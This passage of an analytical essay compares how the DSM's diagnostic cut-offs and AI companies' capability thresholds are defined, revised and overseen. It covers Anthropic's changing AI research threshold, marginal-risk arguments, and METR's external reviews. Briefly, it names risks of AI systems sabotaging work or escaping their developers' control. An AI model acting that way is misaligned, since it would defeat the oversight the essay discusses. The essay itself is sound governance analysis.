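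The stages also explain why high scores on biology tests settle so little. An attacker must succeed at every stage, so the overall chance is the product of the separate chances. Raising one stage from 50% to 100% only doubles the product, while raising another from 1% to 10% multiplies it by ten. AI has helped most with information and planning, and the hardest stages still depend on physical materials and practical skill. (That may not last, because laboratory automation is eroding those barriers.)

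Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold that could be used only once experts have estimated each stage. A model would cross it if simulations put the increase in an attacker's chance of success above a set ratio, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile. For a doubling, this means at least a 10% chance that the model more than doubles the attacker's chance of success. Under the cost rule, 10% is the right line if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad should use the 98th percentile. A ratio also leaves out the absolute risk, since a tiny chance is still tiny when doubled.

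Noise would be a problem even with a clearly defined ratio. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts, Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The samples were small and the results were published without confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

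For AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a minimum compatible with all three leading companies' thresholds, without estimating harm. They propose progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate produce fifteen months of progress, twelve more than usual. The doubled rate in Anthropic's text also adds twelve months of progress if it lasts a year.

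The two rules aren't interchangeable, however, because a company could progress at double speed for ten years without meeting the fivefold rule. A test of that rule on Mythos Preview found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 43.6 points a year on a capability index, compared with 16.4 points earlier, which is 2.66 times as fast. At that pace, Anthropic would get a year ahead of its earlier trend in a little over seven months. The fivefold rule, which is the shared minimum, could therefore fail to trigger during the kind of acceleration that Anthropic's stricter text was written to catch. Like the DSM-5 cut-off for alcohol, the fivefold rule is based on earlier thresholds.

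### Graded levels and early warnings

DSM-5 reduced the effect of its diagnostic threshold for alcohol use disorder by adding grades of severity. The disorder is mild if a patient meets two or three criteria, moderate at four or five, and severe at six or more (*Genetics of substance use disorders*). If one clinician counts five criteria and another counts six, they now disagree about severity but agree that the patient has the disorder. However, the difference between one criterion and two still decides whether the patient is diagnosed at all, and each grade adds another cutoff on which clinicians can disagree.

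A better reason for grades is that, under the cost rule, responses with different costs are worth taking at different chances of danger. Suppose full safeguards are worth adding at a 2% chance of danger, and a round of extra testing costs a tenth as much as the safeguards. If the testing would reliably reveal the danger, it is worth doing at a chance of only 0.2%. A single line therefore makes sense only if the company has a single response, and two levels that lead to the same response might as well be merged.

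AI developers differ in how many levels they use. In the frameworks that Jackson and colleagues compare, Amazon has one threshold for cyberattacks and OpenAI has two. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several companies have tiers that call for action "well before intolerable risk levels are reached". Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have a similar purpose.

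An early warning should sit far enough below the real line to allow for how much a model might improve before the next assessment. If scores on the capability index rise 16.4 points a year, a company that tests every six months needs a margin of about 8 points. At the later pace of 43.6 points a year, its models would use up that margin in about ten weeks, and it would need almost 22 points or much more frequent tests. A margin that was large enough when the company wrote its policy can therefore become too small even if the policy stays the same, and this happens fastest when AI is speeding up AI research.

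The margin must also allow for capabilities that testers fail to bring out. On the simulated network attack, models got up to 59% further when testers raised the computing budget tenfold, with no sign of a plateau. A company that tests with a small budget should therefore set its warning threshold lower than one that tests with a large budget. Otherwise, its tests will trigger the warning only after a determined attacker could already have crossed the line.

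Warning thresholds also become less useful as more models cross them. For example, beating the experts' average on the virology questions no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. Anterola and colleagues include expert-level scores of this kind in their biological proposal only as a precondition. A company that keeps using such a test as a warning will get the same result for every model, and will need a harder test to learn anything about the next one.

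## Do revisions widen or narrow the categories?

Later committees change the thresholds that earlier ones set. Critics of the DSM complain that each new edition widens the definition of mental illness, while critics of AI companies fear that each new policy narrows the definition of a dangerous model, so that more models count as safe.

Category inflation can mean that a revision adds categories or that it makes an existing category easier to fit. If a committee splits one diagnosis into three, the list gets longer, but the number of patients may not change. Millions more people may qualify for a common diagnosis if the committee drops one of its requirements, even though the list stays the same length.

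### Counting the categories

Blashfield, Keeley and colleagues counted the categories in each edition of the DSM for *The Cycle of Classification* (2014). Writers also often quote another series of counts, which differs from this one.

| Edition | Blashfield and colleagues | Another common count |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-I (1952) | 128 | 106 |
| DSM-II (1968) | 193 | 182 |
| DSM-III (1980) | 228 | 265 |
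| DSM-III-R (1987) | 253 | 292 |
| DSM-IV (1994) | 383 | 297 |
| DSM-5 (2013) | 541 | – |

From DSM-III to DSM-IV, the number of categories grew by 68% on one count and by 12% on another. The counts differ because people disagree about what makes a separate category. For example, DSM-IV has one set of codes for a single episode of major depression and another for recurrent episodes, and each set has seven codes for severity or remission. A reader could count major depression as one category, two or 14.

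*The DSM-5: Classification and Criteria Changes* (2013), by Regier, Kuhl and Kupfer, who led the revision, reports that the number of disorders fell from 172 in DSM-IV to 157 in DSM-5. This count excludes subtypes and the leftover categories for patients who fit no specific disorder. The revision added 15 disorders, dropped two and lost another 28 through mergers. Depending on what is counted, DSM-5 is either 41% longer than DSM-IV or 9% shorter, and neither figure shows whether a given patient is more likely to get a diagnosis.

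### Grief and depression

Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the work on DSM-IV, made the best-known case that revisions turn ordinary distress into disorder. In *Saving Normal* (2013), he argued that DSM-5 would label everyday grief, worry, overeating and forgetfulness in old age as mental disorders. He also blamed DSM-IV, because autism diagnoses rose far more than his team had expected after it introduced Asperger's disorder.

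Frances's main example was the bereavement exclusion. Under DSM-IV, clinicians were not supposed to diagnose major depression in someone who had recently lost a loved one unless the symptoms lasted more than two months or included signs of something worse, such as suicidal thoughts or severe impairment. DSM-5 replaced this rule with a note leaving the decision to clinicians' judgment. He pointed out that a widow who is sad, sleeps and eats badly, can't concentrate and has lost interest in things has five symptoms, so she could qualify for a diagnosis of major depression two weeks after the funeral.

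Defenders of the change replied that DSM-IV made no such exception for people who had lost a job or a marriage. Kenneth Kendler, who served on the group revising the mood disorders, had found in a 2008 study with Myers and Zisook that depression after a death was similar in most respects to depression after other stressful events. If the two are alike, an exception for only one makes little sense and might discourage clinicians from treating a bereaved person who needs help.

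Jerome Wakefield and colleagues accepted the similarity but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing in a 2007 study that the exception should extend to other losses. Ramin Mojtabai (2011) followed people in a large national survey for three years. Those who had had one brief depressive episode after a death were no more likely to become depressed during that time than people who had never been depressed. This is the best evidence for Frances's view, since it suggests that the old rule excluded people whose grief would pass.

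The change had a small effect, because DSM-IV already allowed the diagnosis in severe or lasting cases. The new rule mainly affects people with milder symptoms between two weeks and two months after a death. It certainly widens the category, since removing an exclusion can only add cases. A new requirement would narrow it. When a revision both removes exclusions and adds requirements, or changes the terms altogether, nobody can tell from the text alone whether the category has widened or narrowed.

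### The same patients under two editions

Fabiano and Haslam tested the general claim in *Diagnostic Inflation in the DSM* (2020). They collected more than 100 studies in which researchers diagnosed the same people under two consecutive editions, and divided the diagnosis rate under the newer edition by the rate under the older one. If 20 people in a sample meet the old criteria and 25 meet the new ones, the ratio is 1.25 and the criteria have loosened. Because both sets of criteria are applied to the same people, a real change in mental health can't affect the ratio.

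Fabiano and Haslam found no overall loosening from DSM-III to DSM-5, with an average ratio across all disorders close to 1. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and eating disorders became easier to diagnose, but tighter criteria for other disorders offset these changes. DSM-5 raised the age by which some ADHD symptoms must appear from seven to 12, and lowered the number of listed symptoms adults need from six to five. For bulimia, it cut the required frequency of bingeing and purging from twice a week to once.

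An average of 1 doesn't fully refute Frances's complaint. The study compares only disorders that appear in both editions, so it leaves out new disorders, which are half of his complaint. The average also gives no extra weight to common disorders, although loosening the criteria for ADHD affects far more people than tightening those for a rare condition. And researchers who apply criteria carefully in a study may diagnose fewer people than a busy family doctor would. Still, the result rules out the simplest version of the charge, that committees loosen the criteria for every disorder they revise.

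### How DSM-5 narrowed autism

Autism shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a narrower definition. DSM-IV listed several related conditions, including autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and a leftover category for people who fell just short of both. A diagnosis of autistic disorder required six of 12 signs, with at least two from the social list and one from each of two others. DSM-5 merged the conditions into autism spectrum disorder, which requires all three signs of difficulty with social communication and at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour. The number of qualifying combinations of signs fell from 2,027 for autistic disorder to 11 for the new diagnosis.

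Before DSM-5 appeared, two studies applied its draft autism criteria to people whom clinicians had diagnosed under DSM-IV. McPartland, Reichow and Volkmar (2012) found that 60.6% would keep a diagnosis, including 76% of those with autistic disorder but 25% of those with Asperger's disorder. Huerta and colleagues (2012) found that 91% would keep one, in a sample of more than 4,000 children.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the records. McPartland's group reused checklists from the DSM-IV field trial of the early 1990s, which did not cover everything in the new criteria, such as unusual reactions to sounds or textures. A person could therefore fail to meet the new criteria because nobody had recorded the relevant behaviour. Huerta's group had detailed interviews with parents and direct observations, so it had more chances to find each sign. One of its members, Catherine Lord,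 also helped write the new criteria. Kulage, Smaldone and Cohn (2014) pooled 14 studies and estimated that diagnoses would fall by 31%.

Families feared losing school support and medical cover that depended on the label. The American Psychiatric Association therefore added a note to the criteria stating that anyone with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder or the leftover category should receive the new diagnosis. It also created a separate diagnosis for people who have trouble with social communication but no repetitive behaviour.

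Autism diagnoses kept rising after DSM-5 tightened the criteria. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that one in 68 eight-year-olds had autism in 2012 and one in 31 in 2022. DSM-5's note preserving earlier diagnoses can't explain the rise, because most of the children in the later group were born after the manual appeared. Screening, awareness and access to services all changed, and together they outweighed the stricter criteria. A count of diagnoses is therefore a poor guide to whether a definition has become looser.

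### Thresholds added and dropped

AI companies have also changed which dangers they list and how they word each one. In the table below, the bar "fell" if a change means that more models or situations call for action, as when a company adds a threshold, and "rose" if fewer do.

| Date | Company | Change | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Turned its self-replication threshold into a prompt for more testing | Rose |
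| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for AI research | Fell |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Split the AI research threshold into two levels | Same |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Fell |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion | Rose |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation | Fell |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed the lower level for AI research | Rose |
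| February 2026 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems | Fell |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped nuclear and radiological weapons | Rose |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped cyberattacks, which had no threshold yet | Cannot be compared |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote the AI research threshold as two routes | Cannot be compared |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added a lower tier for less severe risks | Fell |
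| May 2026 | Anthropic | Reworded the novel-weapons threshold | Cannot be compared |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Added conditions to the acceleration route | Rose |

Of the 14 changes, five lowered the bar and five raised it. All five that lowered it added new thresholds or tiers. Wherever a company altered or removed an existing threshold and the direction is clear, the bar rose. The lists are getting longer and the older thresholds harder to meet, although 14 changes are too few to establish a trend.

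OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on closely related dangers. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In 2024, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked release. It dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A model that manipulates people well could now cross a threshold at Google DeepMind without crossing one at OpenAI.

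Anthropic never settled what to do about cyberattacks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), it listed them as a danger that might need stronger protection and planned to work out a threshold in a later version. It removed the entry in February 2026. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave no reason for dropping cyberattacks or the nuclear and radiological risks, and suggest that it may have come to see catastrophe from them as unlikely. In August, Mowshowitz called it odd to leave cyber risks out "even now".

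### One threshold in five wordings

Anthropic has rewritten its AI research threshold more often than any other. Under the 2024 text, a model could meet the threshold either by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. In version 2.1, Anthropic split these into separate levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and attached a number to the second. It estimated that computing power for training had grown 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, that better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training had added a factor of 3. Together these make about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of such progress in one would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

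Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the threshold based on an entry-level researcher. The single remaining threshold, which is close to the old AI R&D-5, applies to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. A model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would previously have crossed a threshold but now might not.

The next rewrite moved the threshold in several directions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added a second way to meet it, through models that could replace the company's entire research staff, which can only make the threshold easier to meet. But it also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. On its website, Anthropic called the update minor and said it did not significantly change the policy's substance,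 though the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

In July, Anthropic made the acceleration route harder to meet. Progress now had to be double the fastest extended pace seen without AI's help, as well as double the expected pace. Further acceleration had to be likely, where before it only had to be possible. Suppose a capability index once rose by 10 points a year without AI's help, would now rise by only 6, and in fact rises by 12 because AI is doing much of the research. That pace would count as doubled under the April text, because 12 is twice 6, but not under the July text, because 12 is less than twice 10.

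Anthropic explained that it had in mind cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Progress may then continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating, and the company wanted the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". It also admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### Do bars move when models come near?

The timing looks bad for Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult. Under the policy then in force, it had to treat a model as having crossed the line unless it could show otherwise. Fourteen days later, it abolished the level. The July change took effect one week before the August Risk Report's assessment date for the company's models, and METR later found it plausible that those models had crossed even the stricter line.

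Anthropic has also relaxed requirements other than thresholds at convenient moments. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said the short interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left the thresholds unchanged but removed the requirement to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a weapons threat was more likely to come from many users getting around its filters than from a few employees stealing a model. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the revised security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

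The timing of a revision alone can't prove that a company was dodging its own rules. Companies discover the faults in a threshold when a model gets close to it, because evaluators must then decide what the words mean for the first time, so an honest company would revise at the same moment as an evasive one. The direction of the changes is more informative. Honest corrections should sometimes make an existing threshold easier to cross, but so far all the clear cases have made a threshold harder to cross.

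The best evidence against the suspicion is that companies have declared their thresholds met. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had come near the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI ruled that Astra met the existing threshold and accepted stronger safeguards as a result, although it could have finished the rewrite first and judged Astra by more lenient rules.

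Anthropic's declaration of November 10 is weaker evidence, though it did apply the stricter July wording. Under version 2.1, reaching AI R&D-5 would have required security able to stop theft by foreign governments. Since February, Anthropic has only recommended that standard for the industry as a whole. Declaring in November that the threshold had been reached therefore placed a much smaller burden on the company than it would have a year earlier. Changing what a threshold requires can relieve a company as much as changing the threshold itself, and a reader who compares only the definitions will miss that change.

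Anthropic has a reasonable defence of that change. Williams and Freund recount its argument that very demanding safeguards had given it a reason not to declare a threshold met, which could mislead the public about the risk. A company may report more honestly that it has met a threshold if doing so requires less of it. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections, much as people with an old autism diagnosis kept that diagnosis. Anthropic also had little to gain by avoiding AI R&D-4 itself, because it was already writing the sabotage reports that the level would have required.

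Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change a threshold, or find some way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He doesn't want to forbid this, because companies won't write strict rules if they can never relax them. But he thinks they should need much better reasons to change a rule while a model is being judged under it, and should sometimes follow a rule they have come to think is foolish, even at a real disadvantage. A company could meet most of this demand by judging that model under the old rule and applying the new rule only to later models.

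### Old and new wording on the same models

Psychiatrists settle arguments about whether a revision widened or narrowed a diagnosis by applying the old and new criteria to the same patients, as in the studies that Fabiano and Haslam collected. No AI company appears to have published such a comparison for a capability threshold, although the method would suit the three changes in the table that nobody can compare in another way.

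A company might want to replace the phrase "can do most of a junior researcher's work" with "can finish eight of ten week-long research projects without help". It could ask evaluators to judge each of 20 earlier models it has saved, including some it never released, under both wordings.

| | New wording: yes | New wording: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording: yes | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Old wording: no | 1 | 13 | 14 |
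| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The number of models over the line falls from six to four, a ratio of 0.67, so the new wording is stricter. The totals understate the movement, because three models drop below the line and one moves above it. The company should look most closely at the three that would lose their safeguards. The new wording may be an improvement if they can write excellent code but can't plan a project, but it is probably a mistake if they failed only because they ran out of computing time.

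Some of the four models may have changed classification by chance. To check, the company could ask a second group of evaluators to judge all 20 models under the old wording. If the two groups disagree about five models using the same wording, the four changes are little evidence that the new wording had an effect.

The autism studies also show a risk of applying new wording to old records, which may lack the evidence it requires. If nobody gave the earlier models a week-long project, evaluators working from stored results would have to answer no, and the new wording would look stricter than it is. McPartland's group could not re-interview its patients from the early 1990s, but an AI company that has kept its old models can run the missing test. For a threshold about the pace of a whole company's research, there is no saved model to rerun, so the company would have to keep dated records of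 its progress and apply each wording to those.

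## Who sets the cut-offs, and what does that do to them?

Judging the same cases under old and new wording can show how far a cut-off has moved, but not who wanted to move it. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) has revised the DSM under pressure from campaigners and from the institutions that use its diagnoses, and many of the experts it relied on took money from drug companies. AI companies are also under pressure, and they sell the models that their own thresholds are supposed to restrain.

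### One diagnosis removed, another added

DSM-II listed homosexuality as a sexual deviation. Gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meeting in 1970, and at the 1972 meeting John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, spoke in a mask and under a false name. Robert Spitzer, a member of the APA committee responsible for the manual's categories, met activists at another protest and arranged for them to present their case to the committee. In December 1973, the APA's trustees voted to remove the diagnosis.

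Spitzer wanted a reason for the change that would also apply to other entries. He proposed that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function, and many gay people had neither problem. This idea became part of DSM-III's general definition of mental disorder and the basis for DSM-IV's clinical significance requirement, so the activists' request to delete one entry ended up influencing the cut-off for much of the manual.

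Charles Socarides and other psychoanalysts who considered homosexuality an illness wanted to keep the diagnosis, so they petitioned for a referendum on the trustees' decision to remove it. In 1974 the APA's members upheld the decision by 5,854 to 3,810. The vote settled only whether to overrule the trustees, but critics still cite it as proof that psychiatrists decide by ballot what counts as a disease.

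Some of the best evidence for removal was older than the protests. In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, matched for age, education and intelligence. Experts who read the men's personality tests without knowing which men were gay could not identify them better than chance, and rated the two groups as about equally well adjusted. Hooker had avoided men who were in therapy, so her sample couldn't show how common mental illness was among gay men, but it undermined the claim that homosexuality was itself an illness. The best-known study on the other side, by Irving Bieber and colleagues in 1962, relied on psychoanalysts' descriptions of 106 of their own gay patients.

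The activists therefore seem to have made psychiatrists face evidence they had neglected. The compromise that followed was more clearly political. The trustees replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", which applied to gay people who were distressed by their orientation or wanted to change it. A version of this diagnosis stayed in the manual until 1987, although there was never an equivalent for heterosexuals who were unhappy with their orientation.

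Vietnam veterans wanted a diagnosis added. DSM-I had included a "gross stress reaction" to events such as combat, but DSM-II dropped it. From 1970, veterans in New York met in discussion groups with two sympathetic psychiatrists, Chaim Shatan and Robert Jay Lifton, and described nightmares, numbness and rage that had often begun long after they came home. *PTSD in DSM-III* (1990), by the sociologist Wilbur Scott, describes the campaign that followed. Spitzer was at first unconvinced that the new manual needed such a diagnosis. The veterans and their allies collected cases and worked with researchers who had studied survivors of concentration camps and disasters. Spitzer then set up a committee that included several of the campaigners, and PTSD entered DSM-III in 1980.

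The veterans had an interest in the outcome, because an official diagnosis helped them claim disability payments, but later research showed that they were right about the disorder. A large survey in the late 1980s estimated that 15.2% of men who had served in Vietnam still had PTSD. Dohrenwend and colleagues (2006) rechecked the survey against military records and counted only men with some impairment, which lowered the figure to 9.1%. The early figures therefore probably overstated how many veterans had PTSD. The researchers also found little sign that veterans had invented or exaggerated their experiences, and men with heavier combat exposure had more PTSD.

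### Drug-company money

Drug companies have not needed to campaign, since many of the experts who write the criteria already work with them. In *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (2012), Cosgrove and Krimsky reported that 69% of the DSM-5 task force had ties to the drug industry, compared with 57% for DSM-IV. The proportion was 67% on the mood disorders panel, 83% on the psychotic disorders panel and 100% on the sleep disorders panel. The figures for the two editions come from different kinds of records, so the increase is less certain than the high level in both.

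The APA had tightened its rules for DSM-5. Members had to disclose their ties to industry, could take no more than $10,000 a year from it, and could hold no more than $50,000 in drug-company shares. Unrestricted research grants did not count towards the $10,000 limit. Disclosure also relied on members to report their own ties until a federal database began to list companies' payments to American doctors.

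Davis and colleagues used this database in a 2024 study in the *BMJ*. Of 168 people who worked on DSM-5-TR, 92 were doctors in the United States whose payments from companies would appear in the database. Companies paid 55 of them (60%) a total of about $14.2 million from 2016 to 2019.

Neither study shows that money changed a particular criterion. The removal of the bereavement exclusion is an obvious candidate because it enlarged the possible market for antidepressants, but the panel could also cite research supporting the change. Allen Frances, who thought the decision was bad, generally blamed experts' attachment to their own ideas more than he blamed their income.

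Researchers could test this crudely by taking the studies that diagnosed the same people under two editions and checking whether panels with more drug-company ties loosened their criteria more. The result would be hard to interpret, because companies pay experts on disorders that drugs can treat, and those disorders may differ from the rest in other ways. DSM-5 had only 13 panels, so researchers could also miss a real effect. For now, the figures show that drug companies had plenty of opportunity to influence the manual, but not how often they did.

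### Insurers, schools and courts

People who use a diagnosis can influence the manual without having a representative on its committees. When the APA replaced "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria" in DSM-5, some people wanted it to remove the diagnosis altogether. The APA kept a diagnosis partly because insurers would not pay for treatment without one. It also added a note preserving existing autism diagnoses, in response to families' fear of losing school support. In both cases, the APA was deciding who would get help as well as who had a disorder.

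Courts sometimes take diagnostic cut-offs more literally than clinicians do. Florida barred prisoners with an IQ score above 70 from presenting further evidence of intellectual disability, which would have exempted them from execution. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected the rule by five votes to four, noting that a score of 71 generally reflects a range from 66 to 76. Psychologists had long known about this margin of error, but Florida treated an approximate cut-off as a fixed limit.

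Lawyers can also use a loose word in ways its writers never intended. DSM-IV defined paraphilias, a group of sexual disorders, by recurrent fantasies, urges "or behaviors". In a 2008 editorial, Michael First and Allen Frances, two of the manual's editors, regretted that wording because some evaluators had taken it to mean that sexual offences alone could establish a disorder. In some states, such a diagnosis could help keep an offender confined after a prison sentence.

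People's motives don't reveal whether a change was right. The veterans stood to gain and were largely correct, while Bieber's analysts may have been sincere and still wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the case for a change rests on evidence its supporters did not produce or select, and whether someone with the opposite interest would accept the reasoning. Hooker's blinded experts and the military records helped answer the first question. For most drug-company ties, nobody has found a comparable check.

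### The author is also the judge

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to a threshold and also rule on whether a model has crossed it. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management. The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on each risk report, and the officer settles questions about what the policy means. Anthropic is therefore usually the first to apply its own criteria, whereas the APA's panels wrote criteria that thousands of other people applied.

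The policy contains some internal checks. At least 200 employees must receive the full risk report, staff can report violations anonymously, and since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review. These checks help when leaders overlook something or break a rule, but they help less when the rule itself is too lenient, because everyone inside the company may gain from releasing the model.

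### When rivals don't follow

AI companies defend relaxing their duties with an argument psychiatrists have never needed, that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so one company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic gives this reason for its February 2026 rewrite. It argues that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

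Some of Anthropic's duties under its policy depend on what competitors do. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. It also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, regardless of what its own models can do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
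| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two rows leave a large gap between them, because Anthropic has made no firm promise to delay if several companies are close together and even one is careless or secretive. Under the first row, the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, but it ends as soon as the company no longer believes it has one. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and its company-wide plans for security and monitoring apply whatever its competitors do.

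OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, saying it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

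All these clauses rely on marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what other models already cause. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and 100 would-be attackers a year split evenly among them. If one company blocks attackers, its 25 can move to the other three, and the number of attacks may hardly change. If all four block attackers, they stop all 100. But each company can truthfully report that its own safeguards would make almost no difference, so all four may go without them and none of the 100 would be stopped.

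The argument is weaker for the company with the best model, because the attackers it blocks would have to use a worse one. It is also weaker for accidents inside a company. Suppose each of the four companies has an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of an AI system that it uses internally. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is then 3.9%. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls to 3.5%, even if the other three do nothing. The company's best remaining argument is that the safeguard would slow it down and let someone worse take the lead, but outsiders can rarely check that prediction about its competitors.

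Anthropic has put limits on its use of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the industry's total risk is high and marginal risk helps justify a decision, the company must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. Requiring both approvals makes it harder to decide quietly, but it doesn't provide better information about what competitors are doing.

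### What METR was allowed to publish

An outside reviewer could test such claims if the company let it see and report enough. The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic changed during 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage risks with access to the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to cover how much it removed, whether its reasons are sound, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affects any disagreement.

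In October, Anthropic could veto publication of the review of misalignment risks by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, but it did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but did not alter their conclusions. The veto still matters because readers see only the reviews that a company lets through. If Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have learned that it existed.

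These terms were stricter than those in Anthropic's own policy for a full external review, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. The policy requires a full review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". The company's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether a report meets that description.

METR had better terms in November, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible safety reason, but a company protecting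 its lead would also want to withhold such information. Readers can't separate the two motives, though they can see from METR's disclosure how much they are missing.

### Is METR independent enough?

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It needs that access for much of its work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

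Gyges answers no to the question in the title. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and under the same rule METR might have to as well. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

Rules can partly address the first objection. Anthropic's policy already bars a reviewing organisation from holding a financial interest in the company, and bars the individuals involved and their superiors from having family, romantic or household ties to its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month after Gyges's article, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company had also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. With several evaluators, Anthropic depends less on one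 group's friendships, but it still chooses the evaluators, subject to the Trust's approval for a full external review.

METR's record also counts against the harshest reading, because METR (2026) publicly judged Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 inadequate, which a captive reviewer probably wouldn't have done. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but it can't make Anthropic change a threshold or hold back a model. Banks also have supervisors working inside them, but those supervisors act for a government that can punish the bank.

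### Who else could write the thresholds?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A shared body could give the three companies one set of definitions and could probably revise them faster than a legislature could. In one respect, it would resemble the APA, a private association whose manual gained public authority because everyone used it. But the APA has tens of thousands of members, few of whom would lose much if a committee changed one diagnosis. Every change to a threshold would directly affect all three companies, and they could settle on wording that all their current models can meet.

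*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy paper, proposes that government bodies set the cut-offs instead of AI companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define the levels of a common hazard scale and the safeguards for each. The scale would be modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

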